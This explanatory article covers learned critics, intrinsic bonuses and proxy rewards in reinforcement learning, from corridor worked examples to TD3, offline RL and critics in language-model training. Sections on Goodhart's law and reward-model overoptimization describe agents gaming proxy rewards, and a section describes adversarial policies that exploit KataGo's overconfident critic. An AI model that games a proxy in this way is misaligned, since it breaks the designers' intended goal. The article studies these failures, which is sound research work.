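# Learned critics, intrinsic bonuses and intrinsic penalties as stand-ins for reward in reinforcement learning

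## Why agents learn from internal signals, and how to tell whether a signal tracks the goal

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which behaviour earns the most reward. The agent acts in an environment, such as a video game or a web browser, and receives a numerical reward when the task goes well. In many tasks that reward comes only at the end, after hundreds or thousands of actions. Designers therefore add signals that the agent can compute itself at every step, such as a running estimate of the reward still to come, a bonus for reaching somewhere new, or a penalty for a dangerous move. These internal signals often speed up learning and sometimes make it possible, but they can diverge from the reward they stand in for.

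### Basic terms and a worked example

*A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) sets out the standard vocabulary. At each step the agent is in a *state*, its current situation, and takes an *action*, which changes the state and may earn a reward. The agent's *policy* is the rule it uses to pick actions. In current systems this is usually a neural network that turns a state into a probability for each possible action. The *return* from a given step is the sum of the rewards from that step onward, with each later reward multiplied by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay. The *value* of a state is the return the agent can expect from that state, on average, if it keeps following its current policy. The aim of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return.

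A corridor of four cells, A, B, C and D, with a goal beyond D, illustrates these terms. The agent can step left or right (a step left from A leaves it in A). Entering the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the attempt, and every other step gives 0. Let γ be 0.9 and let the policy be always to step right. D has a value of 1 because the next step brings the full reward. From C the reward comes one step later, so C has a value of 0.9. B has a value of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and A has a value of 0.729. An agent that knows these four values could reach D by always moving to the neighbour with the higher value, even though none of those steps gives a reward.

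The 1 at the goal is the *external reward*, the reward that the task itself gives. It may not fully capture what the designer wants. For example, the agent gets the same reward for reaching the goal whether or not it breaks something in the corridor on the way. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) argue in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* that for complex real tasks it is often better to treat the reward function as a proxy for the true objective than as its definition. That gap is a separate problem. In this section, an internal signal tracks the goal to the extent that it tracks the external reward.

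### Why a late reward is hard to learn from

External reward is *sparse* when it is zero at nearly every step. The agent must then reach the reward by chance before it can learn from it. An untrained agent that steps left or right by coin toss walks straight from A to the goal one time in 16. In a corridor of twenty cells, it does so about one time in a million. The problem is worse in tasks with many dimensions. *Unbiased Methods for Multi-Goal RL* (Blier and Ollivier, 2021) shows that in a noisy environment with n dimensions, the chance of landing within a distance ε of a target shrinks like ε to the power n. In six dimensions, halving ε therefore divides the chance by 64. In the paper's experiments, a standard method already failed to learn at six dimensions.

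When a reward arrives, the agent has to work out which of its actions caused it, a task known as the credit assignment problem. Pignatelli and colleagues illustrate it with a small branching maze in which the first move alone determines whether the agent will reach the reward. The later moves don't affect the outcome but happen closer to the reward, and a learning rule that credits every action equally will reinforce them as much as the first.

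Language models have made the problem larger. They produce text one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time, and developers often train them with a single reward for a correct final answer. According to Zhang's *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of work up to July 2026, one attempt takes about 500 tokens for easy mathematics and 10,000 to 30,000 or more for hard competition problems. When the model also uses tools, an attempt takes from 10 to more than 100 turns, and often 100,000 to 500,000 tokens. Several popular training methods give every token equal credit or blame for the final result, so in a failed attempt, a wrong tool call at turn 3 receives the same blame as dozens of correct actions after it. According to *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of such agents, a reward that comes only at the end becomes sparser and noisier per step as the task lengthens. *Self-Credit*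 (October 2026) is one recent attempt at a remedy, in which the model cites the turns it rates as critical and training gives those turns more weight.

### How an internal signal enters learning

A *critic* is a learned function that estimates value. Its estimate is a forecast, not a reward. One common learning rule subtracts the forecast from the return. Suppose the agent walks from B to the goal for a return of 0.81, and the critic's estimate for B was 0.5. The difference, 0.31, estimates the *advantage*, which is how much better an action is than the policy's average choice in the same state. Training then makes the action more likely, in proportion to that difference. If the critic had estimated 0.81, the policy would not have changed. Other rules, such as temporal-difference learning, calculate the return using the critic's estimate for the next cell in place of rewards that have not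 yet arrived. An error in the critic does more harm here because it becomes part of the target the agent learns from.

An *intrinsic reward* is a reward that the agent computes itself. The agent trains on the external reward plus some multiple of the intrinsic one. The added amount is a bonus if it is positive and a penalty if it is negative. Adding it changes the quantity that training maximises, whereas subtracting a forecast in the learning rule does not.

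Some signals replace the external reward entirely. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) examines such methods for language models. In one, the model answers the same question many times, and training treats the most frequent answer as correct, so it needs no answer key. Only an outside check can then show whether the signal still agrees with the external reward.

### Three tests of tracking

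The *returns test* checks whether an estimate matches measured returns. A researcher places the agent in one state many times, lets it follow its policy to the end, and averages the returns to get the state's Monte Carlo value. In the corridor, a sound critic should give 0.81 for B. Zhang applies the same standard to language-model training, where critics and automated judges remain proxies until someone calibrates them against actual continuations or interventions. A transcript is not enough for this, because feeding the text of a past session back into a model does not restore the files or web pages as they were. Zhang gives an extreme case in which a hidden coin toss determines the agent's action and every recorded attempt ends with a reward of 1. These records are equally consistent with the action raising the average reward by a half or lowering it by a half.

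Blier and Ollivier analyse hindsight experience replay, a widely used method that can fail this test. It trains an agent on attempts that missed their target as if the agent had been aiming for wherever it ended up. They prove that the method is unbiased when each action has exactly one possible outcome. When outcomes are random, it overrates actions that happened to turn out well. Their counterexample adds an action that sends the agent to a random state and keeps it there permanently. Because hindsight replay counts each of these states as a success, it overestimates the action's value, and the agent learns to choose it every time.

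A signal passes the *best-policy test* if the policy that earns the most external reward is still the best one after the designer adds the signal. Suppose the corridor gives the agent a bonus of 0.2 each time it enters B. Walking from A to the goal now earns 0.2 + 0.729 = 0.929. Shuttling between A and B forever earns 0.2 on every second step, for a total of 0.2 / (1 − 0.81), or about 1.05. The best policy under the combined reward therefore never reaches the goal, and the same is true for any bonus above about 0.17. Potential-based shaping is a form of added reward whose construction guarantees that it passes the test.

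A stricter version of this test compares all policies, not only the best. Karwowski and colleagues use an angle between two reward functions that is zero exactly when both rank every policy in the same order. Few proxies can meet that standard. In 2022, Joar Skalse and colleagues defined "unhackable" pairs of rewards and found that, except in trivial cases, the two rewards must rank policies in the same order (recounted in Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*).

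The *optimisation test* checks whether external reward keeps rising while the agent trains on the signal. It requires a curve for the signal and another for external reward, and drift appears as a widening gap between them.

A signal can pass one of these tests and fail another. A critic that gives 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 for the four cells fails the returns test in all of them, yet an agent that moves to the neighbour with the higher estimate still walks to the goal. If the bonus for entering B is reduced to 0.1, shuttling earns about 0.53 and walking to the goal earns 0.829, so the signal passes the best-policy test. But an agent that has not yet found the goal has received only the bonus, and training may settle on shuttling before the agent reaches the goal. External reward then stays at zero, and the signal fails the optimisation test.

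The opposite mismatch matters more in practice. Suppose there is a dead-end alcove beside B that the current policy never enters. The critic is exactly right in all four cells, but it has no data from the alcove and gives it a value of 2. The critic therefore has no error on the states the agent visits, yet an agent that starts choosing moves by the critic's estimates will step into the alcove and earn nothing. Karwowski and colleagues make the general point about reward functions learned from data: optimisation changes which situations the agent meets, so accuracy on the training data does not guarantee good behaviour afterwards.

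### Why optimising a proxy often helps first and harms later

Goodhart's law is the informal principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In reinforcement learning, it predicts that as an agent optimises a proxy, external reward will rise at first and then fall, even though the proxy keeps rising.

The best-known measurement of this curve comes from language models. Collecting enough human judgments was too expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the human raters with a large reward model, a network that scores responses. They treated its scores as the true reward and used them to label which response in each pair was better. They then trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on these labels and optimised a language model against them. Some runs used reinforcement learning, and others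 used best-of-n selection, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Let d be the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the model's output has moved from its starting point. The true reward followed d(α − βd) under best-of-n and d(α − β log d) under reinforcement learning, where α and β are constants fitted to each proxy. The best-of-n formula peaks at d = α/(2β) and then declines. Larger proxies and more training data made the decline gentler.

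Random error in the proxy does not explain the decline. Suppose the proxy equals the true reward plus independent noise, and the reward and noise are normally distributed with the same variance. On average, each additional point of proxy score then brings half a point of true reward, so the true reward rises more slowly than the proxy but never falls. Gao and colleagues conclude that the fall they observed must come from either noise with a different distribution or some other mechanism.

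Karwowski and colleagues give a geometric explanation of why optimizing a proxy can first raise the true reward and then lower it. They describe each policy by how often it takes each action in each state. Expected reward is then a linear function of those frequencies, and the possible policies form a solid with flat faces. Early in training, a step that improves the proxy usually improves the true reward as well. Once the policy reaches a face, it can only move along it, and the direction that raises the proxy there may lower the true reward. In tests on small artificial environments, with randomly drawn rewards and a range of proxies for each, the true reward fell in 19.3 percent of experiments. This percentage depends on the environments they sampled and is not an estimate for real projects, but it shows that a mismatch between proxy and true reward often does no visible damage.

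In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) derive that the expected true reward under best-of-n selection changes direction at most once as n grows, so it can rise steadily, fall steadily, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. Their theorem claims this for any bounded true reward, which is too broad. If responses are ranked by proxy score, and the true reward is 1 for the bottom half and for those between the 90th and 99th percentiles, and 0 for the rest, the expected true reward is 0.5ⁿ + 0.99ⁿ − 0.9ⁿ. This falls from 0.59 at n = 1 to 0.37 at n = 3, rises to 0.71 at n = 25, and falls again to 0.05 at n = 300. The result does hold when the true reward changes direction at most once along the proxy's ranking, as it would if responses improved with their proxy score up to some level and got worse above it. It applies to selection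 among finished responses, and a reinforcement learning run need not follow it.

Signals that replace the external reward show the same pattern. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* compares training on a model's own majority answers with training on the correct answers. The two performed similarly at first, but accuracy under the majority signal then collapsed while the signal kept rising. According to *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026), for a single problem, training pushes the model further towards its initial majority answer, which helps if that answer was right and hurts if it was wrong.

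Training a proxy on more data raises the true reward it can deliver before the decline, but only slowly. Aouad and colleagues repeated the 2022 design with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward and trained smaller proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest true reward that selection could reach grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If the gain were strictly proportional to that square root, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by only about 40 percent. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well for the smallest proxy, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the exact formula. The researchers selected and reweighted existing responses rather than training a policy, and they propose testing policy training and real human preferences next.

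## How a critic turns a late reward into step-by-step feedback, and where its estimates go wrong

A critic provides feedback before the reward arrives because training can compare its estimates for successive states. An action probably helped if the estimate rises after it, and probably hurt if the estimate falls. The temporal-difference error makes this comparison exact, and most methods that use a critic rely on it.

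### The temporal-difference error on the corridor

The return from any step equals the next reward plus γ times the return from the following step. On average, the same relation holds for true values: the value of a state is the expected reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state. The estimates V of a half-trained critic violate this relation, and the temporal-difference error δ measures by how much:

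δ = r + γV(next state) − V(present state)

Here r is the reward the agent has just received, and V(next state) counts as 0 when the attempt ends. After each step, training adds αδ to the estimate for the current state, where the learning rate α is a number between 0 and 1. Researchers call this *bootstrapping* because the target of the update, r + γV(next state), contains one of the critic's own estimates.

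Suppose every estimate in the four-cell corridor starts at 0, α is 0.5, and the agent always steps right. On the first attempt, δ is 0 in A, B and C, because those steps earn nothing and lead to cells with an estimate of 0. The step from D into the goal earns 1, so δ is 1 and the estimate for D rises to 0.5. On the second attempt, the step from C still earns nothing but leads to a cell with an estimate of 0.5, so δ is 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45 and the estimate for C rises to 0.225. Each further attempt carries value back by one more cell.

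| After attempt | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.23 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.62 | 0.94 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| True value | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

The estimate for A first rises on the fourth attempt. In a corridor of twenty cells, the first cell's estimate would stay at 0 until the twentieth attempt. A critic trained on complete returns would learn faster in the four-cell corridor, since the first attempt would raise all four estimates. But a complete return includes the randomness of every later action and outcome, so two attempts from the same state can give very different returns in a long, random task. A bootstrapped target includes the randomness of only one step, plus any error in the critic's estimate for the next state.

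Once the estimates are accurate, δ provides feedback on individual actions. A step right from B gives δ = 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.81 = 0, while a step left gives δ = 0.9 × 0.729 − 0.81, or about −0.15. Neither step earns external reward, yet the agent gets a negative signal as soon as it moves away from the goal. With an exact critic, the average δ of an action equals its advantage.

### Actor-critic learning and the baseline

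An *actor-critic* method trains a policy, the actor, alongside a critic. One common version, the policy gradient, repeats a short cycle. The agent runs its current policy for a batch of steps, and the rewards and the critic's estimates yield an advantage estimate for each action. Training then adjusts the policy's parameters in the average direction of

(advantage estimate) × ∇log π(action | state)

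where π(action | state) is the probability that the policy gives to the action, and ∇ is the gradient, the direction in parameter space that raises a quantity fastest. A positive estimate makes the action more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. The cycle ends by refitting the critic to the new data.

When the advantage estimate is simply the return minus the critic's estimate for the present state, the subtracted estimate serves only as a reference level, known as a *baseline*. An inaccurate baseline might seem likely to push the policy in a wrong direction, but on average it doesn't. Let b(s) be any number that depends on the state and not on the chosen action. Subtracting it changes the average update in that state by

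−b(s) Σ π(a | s) ∇log π(a | s) = −b(s) Σ ∇π(a | s) = −b(s) ∇1 = 0

where the sums run over all actions a. The first equality holds because ∇log π is ∇π divided by π. The second holds because the probabilities always add up to 1, and the gradient of a constant is 0. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, prove a more general version in which the baseline may also depend on all earlier states and actions.

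A good baseline reduces the noise in the updates. Suppose an agent chooses between two actions by coin toss, and the returns are 101 for one and 100 for the other. Let a single parameter control the choice, so that ∇log π is 0.5 for the better action and −0.5 for the worse one. Without a baseline, the update is 50.5 after the better action and −50 after the worse one. The average update is 0.25 toward the better action, but estimating it would take many samples. With a baseline of 100.5, the update is 0.25 in both cases.

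### How λ lets critic error into the policy

Subtracting the full return's baseline leaves the noise of all later steps in place. To reduce it, an advantage estimate can count real rewards for k steps and then use the critic's estimate for the state the agent has reached. A small k gives little noise but depends heavily on the critic, and a large k does the reverse. *Generalized advantage estimation*, the method that Schulman and colleagues introduced in this form, averages over every k, with weights proportional to λ raised to the power k − 1. The parameter λ lies between 0 and 1, and the average simplifies to a sum of temporal-difference errors:

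advantage estimate = δₜ + (γλ)δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

At λ = 0, only the first error remains. At λ = 1, the intermediate estimates cancel, leaving the full return minus the baseline, which the proof above covers. When λ is below 1, inaccuracies in the critic's later estimates no longer cancel.

Suppose the critic in the corridor is right everywhere except in C, where it gives 0.5 instead of 0.9. The agent is in B and steps right, as its policy always does, so the true advantage is 0. The error at B is 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.81 = −0.36, and the next one, at C, is 0.9 × 1 − 0.5 = 0.4. The advantage estimate is therefore −0.36 + 0.9λ × 0.4, which equals −0.36(1 − λ). It is 0 at λ = 1, which is correct, and −0.018 at λ = 0.95. At λ = 0 it is −0.36, which is worse than the −0.15 for a step left, so training would push the agent away from the goal.

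In experiments with simulated robots, Schulman and colleagues found that values of λ just below 1 worked best. The best range was 0.92 to 0.99 for balancing a pole on a cart and 0.96 to 0.99 for a two-legged robot learning to walk. When a two-legged robot had to stand up from the floor, 0.96 and 1 did about equally well. They report that λ = 0 led to excessive bias and poor performance. They consider bias a more serious problem than noise, because more data reduces noise but can't correct a policy that training steers in the wrong direction.

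The method updates the policy using the old critic, then refits the critic. If it refitted the critic first and the critic fitted the latest batch perfectly, every δ in that batch could become 0, and the policy would learn nothing from the batch.

### Why the highest estimate is usually too high

Many methods train a critic to estimate Q(s, a), the return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards, rather than the value of the state alone. *Q-learning* uses the target r + γ max Q(next state, a), which takes the highest estimate over all actions in the next state. Taking the maximum introduces a systematic error even when each estimate is right on average.

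Suppose a state has ten actions, each truly worth 0, and each estimate has an independent error drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The ten estimates average 0 in expectation, but their maximum averages about 1.54, because taking the maximum selects the action with the highest error. With two actions, the maximum would average about 0.56.

Bootstrapping passes this excess to earlier states. Suppose all ten actions lead to another state of the same kind, with its own ten worthless actions and its own errors. Each target in the earlier state is then too high by 0.9 × 1.54, or 1.38, and taking the maximum over the new errors adds another 1.54. The highest estimate is therefore too high by 2.92, and one state further back the excess is 4.17. In a long enough chain the excess approaches 15.4, even though the task never gives any reward. This is an extreme case,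 because real critics share information between states and average some of the noise away, but their excess accumulates in the same way. *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger, 2018) shows that a bootstrapped estimate equals the expected return minus the discounted sum of the temporal-difference errors that training has left uncorrected.

Robots with continuous joint forces have too many possible actions to compare them all and pick the one the critic rates highest, so methods for such tasks often adjust the policy directly to raise the critic's estimate of its action. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that this also produces overestimation. They compare a small policy update that follows the critic with an equally small one that follows the true values. The critic's estimate for the first policy is at least as high as its estimate for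 the second, and the second policy's true value is at least as high as the first's. So if the critic doesn't underestimate the second policy on average, its estimate for the first must be at least as high as the first policy's true value.

To see whether critics overestimate in practice, they trained Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient, an established actor-critic method, for a million steps on two simulated robots, one that walks and one that hops. They averaged the critic's estimates over 10,000 states and compared them with the average return from 1,000 attempts under the current policy. The estimates were clearly too high on both robots. This overestimation can sustain itself because when the critic overrates a poor action, training makes that action more likely, and later targets build on the inflated estimate.

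### Taking the smaller of two estimates

One remedy is to choose an action with one critic and estimate its value with another. *Double Q-learning*, which Hado van Hasselt proposed in 2010, trains two critics for this purpose. In the example with ten worthless actions, the second critic's estimate for the action that the first critic rates highest is 0 on average, provided that the two critics' errors are independent.

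The two critics' errors are rarely independent. A popular version for deep networks uses an older copy of the critic as the second critic. Fujimoto and colleagues found that the policy changes so slowly in actor-critic training that the two copies stay nearly identical, so the overestimation remains. Training two separate critics helped more, but both still learned from the same stored experience and used each other's estimates in their targets.

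Their own method, TD3 (Twin Delayed Deep Deterministic policy gradient), uses the smaller of the two estimates in the target. It also updates the policy less often than the critics and adds a little random noise to the action used to compute the target. According to *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a thesis that builds on TD3, the noise gives nearby actions similar values, so the policy can't exploit a narrow spike in the critic's estimates. In the 2018 experiments, TD3 greatly reduced the overestimation and matched or exceeded the best existing methods on seven simulated control tasks.

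The smaller estimate is often too low. If the first critic picks the action it rates highest among the ten worthless ones, the smaller of the two estimates for that action averages about −0.05. For an action that neither critic singled out, the smaller estimate averages −0.56. *Parameter-free Reduction of the Estimation Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes this underestimation as a side effect that several experiments had confirmed. Fujimoto and colleagues accept it as the lesser problem because training steers the policy away from underrated actions but towards overrated ones, which spreads the errors in their estimates. Underestimation can still lead the agent to neglect a good action.

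### Actions that the data never contain

An agent that can act in its environment eventually corrects some of its critic's mistakes. In the earlier example, the critic wrongly values the alcove beside B at 2. If entering the alcove ends the attempt and earns 0, the first visit lowers the estimate to 1 with α = 0.5. A second visit lowers it to 0.5, below the 0.81 for a step right, so the agent returns to the corridor.

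In *offline* reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed record of past attempts and can't try new actions. If the record contains only walks from A to the goal, nothing corrects the estimate of 2, and Q-learning still includes it in its maximum. The error then spreads to the recorded step from A to B, whose target becomes 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 instead of 0.729. More training on the same record will fit this wrong target more closely.

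Conservative methods address this in two main ways. One limits the maximum to actions in the record, or ones close to them. In B, that leaves only the step right, so the target for A returns to 0.729. The other lowers the estimates of unrecorded actions during training until none of them is the highest. Both also prevent the agent from discovering that an unrecorded action is good. If the alcove held a real reward of 2, a fully conservative agent trained on this record would still walk past it.

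### How closely critics match measured returns

The policy-gradient methods described earlier don't take a maximum over estimates, but their critics' estimates can also be far from the true values. *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) examined two such methods, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) and Trust Region Policy Optimization, on simulated robots. The critics fitted the training targets well, even on held-out data, but their estimates for a walking robot were off by about 50 percent compared with actual returns.

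A critic can match its targets and still miss the true values because the targets contain earlier estimates. On the third attempt in the corridor, the target for B is 0.9 × 0.225, or about 0.2. A critic that output this value would have no training error in B, but its estimate would be 75 percent below the true value of 0.81. A low training loss is therefore weak evidence that a critic passes the returns test.

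Ilyas and colleagues then compared the noise in the policy's updates when the baseline was the agent's own critic, when it was a much more accurate critic fitted to five million steps, and when there was no baseline. The accurate critic reduced the noise far more than the agent's own. At the usual batch size of about 2,000 steps, the agent's own critic was only slightly better than no baseline. Even so, agents trained without a baseline earned almost ten times less reward than agents trained with their own critic. Evidently, an inaccurate critic can be very useful, and its average error is a poor measure of how much it helps.

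One reason is that some errors matter less than others. If a critic's estimates are all too high by 5 and γ is 0.9, every δ falls by 0.5 whatever the agent does, so actions still compare the same way. The exception is a step that ends an attempt, because no later estimate offsets the excess there. A method proposed in 2020 used this idea by training the critic to minimise the variance of its errors, to make them similar across states, and correcting the average error separately. In tests with simulated robots, these critics fitted their training targets less closely than ordinary ones, but their estimates were closer to the true values for much of training, and the agents earned more reward.

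*Improving Deep Policy Gradients with Value Function Search* (Marchesini and Amato, 2023) reports that critics still converged to poor solutions and fit actual returns poorly. Its method searches among slightly altered copies of the critic for one that fits better, without collecting more experience. This raised returns on standard robot-control tasks, which suggests that part of the critic's error came from how it was trained and not only from a lack of data.

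### A critic that was certain of winning a lost game

These measurements compare a critic's estimates with returns in situations that ordinary training produces. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) instead used an opponent to search for situations in which the critic is wrong. They tested KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which learns by playing against itself. Its network has one output that proposes moves and another, the critic, that estimates the probability of winning. A search procedure uses both to examine possible continuations before each move. Researchers measure the amount of search in *visits*, roughly the number of positions considered per move.

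The adversary, a second program, was trained only on games against a fixed copy of KataGo. It could query KataGo's network but had no access to its weights. Its training used about 14 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo. The adversary won 97.3 percent of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, where KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. When KataGo used ten million visits, which can take over an hour per move, the adversary still won 72 percent of 50 games.

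Human amateurs easily beat the adversary, but it beats KataGo by leading it to form a large ring of connected stones and then capturing all of it. For most of such a game, KataGo's critic typically estimated KataGo's chance of winning at more than 99 percent. The estimate then dropped sharply, often just one move before the capture. In some games it swung back and forth before settling on a loss. The adversary's own critic gave less confident estimates, which changed much more slowly.

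Self-play rarely produces the ring positions the adversary sets up, so KataGo's critic had little data from them. More search improved KataGo's judgement of decisive positions and lowered the adversary's win rate, but it didn't remove the weakness. A Go expert on the research team learned the adversary's strategy from game records and, without computer help, won more than 90 percent of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. This failure isn't evidence that the critic is inaccurate in normal games, where KataGo remained far stronger than any human, but it shows that a program can perform well on average and still make near-certain estimates that are completely wrong.

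From December 2022, KataGo's developer started a small share of its self-play games, initially 0.08 percent, from ring positions. Later networks defended well against the original adversary, but after further training against one of them, the adversary won 47 percent of games at 4,096 visits, again with a ring. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, repeated the attack on newer networks that had received over twice as much of this defensive training. A newly trained adversary won 56 percent of games against the newest network, from May 2024, at 65,536 visits. Another adversary won 91 percent of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits by exploiting a different weakness. It got KataGo to give away two stones in a position where the rules against repetition then prevented KataGo from recapturing.

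Tseng and colleagues also tried a defence in which, over nine rounds, they trained KataGo against the latest adversary and then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. The final version of KataGo reliably beat the adversaries it had trained against, but a new adversary, trained with less than 5 percent of the defender's computing power, won 81 percent of games against it at 512 visits. The new adversary used another form of the ring attack.

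Changing the type of network doesn't remove the weakness either. KataGo and the other vulnerable programs all used convolutional networks, which process the board through small local filters, so Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a vision transformer instead. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, puts the program's strength just below superhuman level at 32,768 visits and reports that the ring attack still works against it. The team considers self-play a likely cause, because a program that only plays copies of itself may never have to learn how these rings can fail.

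### When the critic and the policy disagree

A critic's high estimate for an outcome doesn't mean that the policy will pursue it. For example, heroin would strongly activate the brain's reward system in a person who has never taken it, and a critic that had learned from the experience would rate it very highly. The person still avoids heroin because their habits formed from feedback on things they have done, and they have never taken it. However, people also choose by imagining outcomes, and something like a critic may evaluate what they imagine. Someone who pictures addiction and withdrawal as well as the initial high may give taking heroin a low value. On this view, the critic directly influences choices that involve planning but affects habits only indirectly.

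Reinforcement learning algorithms also differ in how directly a critic's errors affect behaviour. In a policy-gradient method such as PPO, the critic helps grade only actions the agent has taken, so a high estimate for a state the agent never reaches has no direct effect on its behaviour. TD3 adjusts the policy towards actions to which the critic assigns high values, including ones the agent has never tried. KataGo uses its critic when searching for each move, so a wrong estimate can change its play without further training.

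*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reports a direct disagreement between an actor and its critic. The researchers used PPO to train an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which the agent runs through a level full of obstacles and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers then placed it at random, the agent still avoided the obstacles competently but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

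Langosco and colleagues tested the critic on 950 images from different parts of the levels, with and without a coin in view. Its estimates were much higher near the end of the level, and the coin made no discernible difference. During training, reaching the coin had always coincided with reaching the end, so the external reward did not train the critic to distinguish them.

They then altered the game so that the agent could pass through the end wall. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, so an agent that acted on those estimates would have stopped there or turned back after passing through. In all 114 cases in which the agent reached the wall, it kept running right. The actor had learned to move right, while the critic had learned to value being at the wall, and neither matched the external reward, which came from the coin. Anyone who used the critic to predict the agent's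 behavior would therefore have been wrong. The researchers add that an actor could go wrong in this way even if its critic had learned the true values.

Placing the coin randomly in just 2 percent of the training levels made the agents run past it much less often in the test levels, and doing so in a larger share of the training levels reduced the error further.

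## Critics in the training of language models

Developers often train language models on problems whose answers a program can check. Each token the model writes is an action, and the state is the prompt plus all the tokens so far. At the end of the response, the program gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The discount factor is usually 1, so a correct answer earns the same return however long the response is. The value of a *prefix*, the text up to a given point, is therefore the probability that the model will reach a correct answer from there.

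Writing a token changes the state only by adding that token to the text, so a token's advantage is the change it makes to the chance of success. If the model has a 60 percent chance of solving a problem and a false claim cuts this to 10 percent, the advantages of the claim's tokens sum to −0.5. An exact critic would therefore locate the mistake even though the checker tests only the final answer.

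### Why many laboratories dropped the critic

Early systems for training language models by reinforcement learning used PPO, with a critic that was typically a second copy of the language model with an output layer that produces a single number. As Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026) recount in *LE CRITIQUE*, the field has since shifted towards methods without a critic. Running a second large network takes a lot of compute, and a poorly fitted critic can do worse than a much simpler baseline.

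The best-known alternative to a learned critic is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Zhihong Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024. The model answers the same question several times, and each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward. If two of eight answers are correct, the average is 0.25, so every token in the correct answers gets an advantage of 0.75 and every token in the wrong ones gets −0.25. The original version also rescales these advantages. The average needs no training, so it can be used from the first update.

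A group average can't show which part of an answer helped. If all the answers in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the question. Training also has to wait for the slowest answer in each group. Venkatraman and colleagues calculate that, for a question the model solves half the time, going from 8 answers to 16 reduces the baseline's standard error only from 0.19 to 0.13, while halving the number of different questions in a batch of the same size.

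### Repairing the critic for long answers

In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) investigated why PPO failed when a model had to reason at length before answering. Soon after training began, the model's answers became much shorter and its scores fell. The rule-based checker was unlikely to favour short answers, so the researchers looked for the cause in the advantages.

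Yuan and colleagues found a problem with the common practice of initialising the critic from a reward model. A reward model learns to score only finished answers and tends to give unfinished text a low score, so the critic's estimates rise as an answer gets longer, whether or not the answer is improving. Each rise produces a positive temporal-difference error, and these errors add up, so the earliest tokens get the largest advantages. The researchers conclude that this bias pushed the language model towards short answers.

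The other problem was the usual setting of λ = 0.95. For a token 100 places before the end, the final reward has a weight of only 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.006, in the critic's training target. The rest of the target comes from the critic's own later estimates. In an answer of several thousand tokens, most of the critic's targets therefore depend almost not at all on whether the answer was correct.

Value-Calibrated PPO (VC-PPO) makes two changes to ordinary PPO. First, *value pretraining* fits the critic to answers from a fixed policy before the main training starts. Second, the critic and the policy use separate values of λ. The critic trains with λ = 1, so the target for every token is the final reward, while the policy keeps λ = 0.95 to speed up learning. On recent problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), the score rose from 5.6 with ordinary PPO to 49.0 with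 VC-PPO.

The paper also claims that an arbitrary critic adds no bias to the policy's updates, even at the smaller λ. This is wrong, because the derivation removes only the baseline. Errors in the critic's later estimates still bias the updates, as in the corridor example with a wrong estimate for C. At λ = 0.95, the next 60 temporal-difference errors carry about 95 percent of the weight, so the update for most tokens in a long answer depends almost entirely on the critic.

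*VAPO* (2025), from the same company, ByteDance, makes the policy's λ depend on the length of the answer:

λ = 1 − 1/(αl)

Here l is the number of tokens in the answer and α is a constant. The weights on the temporal-difference errors then add up to roughly αl, so they cover a similar fraction of a short answer and a long one. With α = 0.05, for example, λ is 0.98 for an answer of 1,000 tokens and 0.998 for one of 10,000.

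In April 2025, *VAPO* reported a score of 60.4 on the 2024 AIME problems with a 32-billion-parameter model. This was more than 10 points above the reported results of two critic-free methods on the same model. However, *VAPO* also combines several techniques from critic-free methods with extra training on correct answers, so it is unclear how much of the lead comes from the critic.

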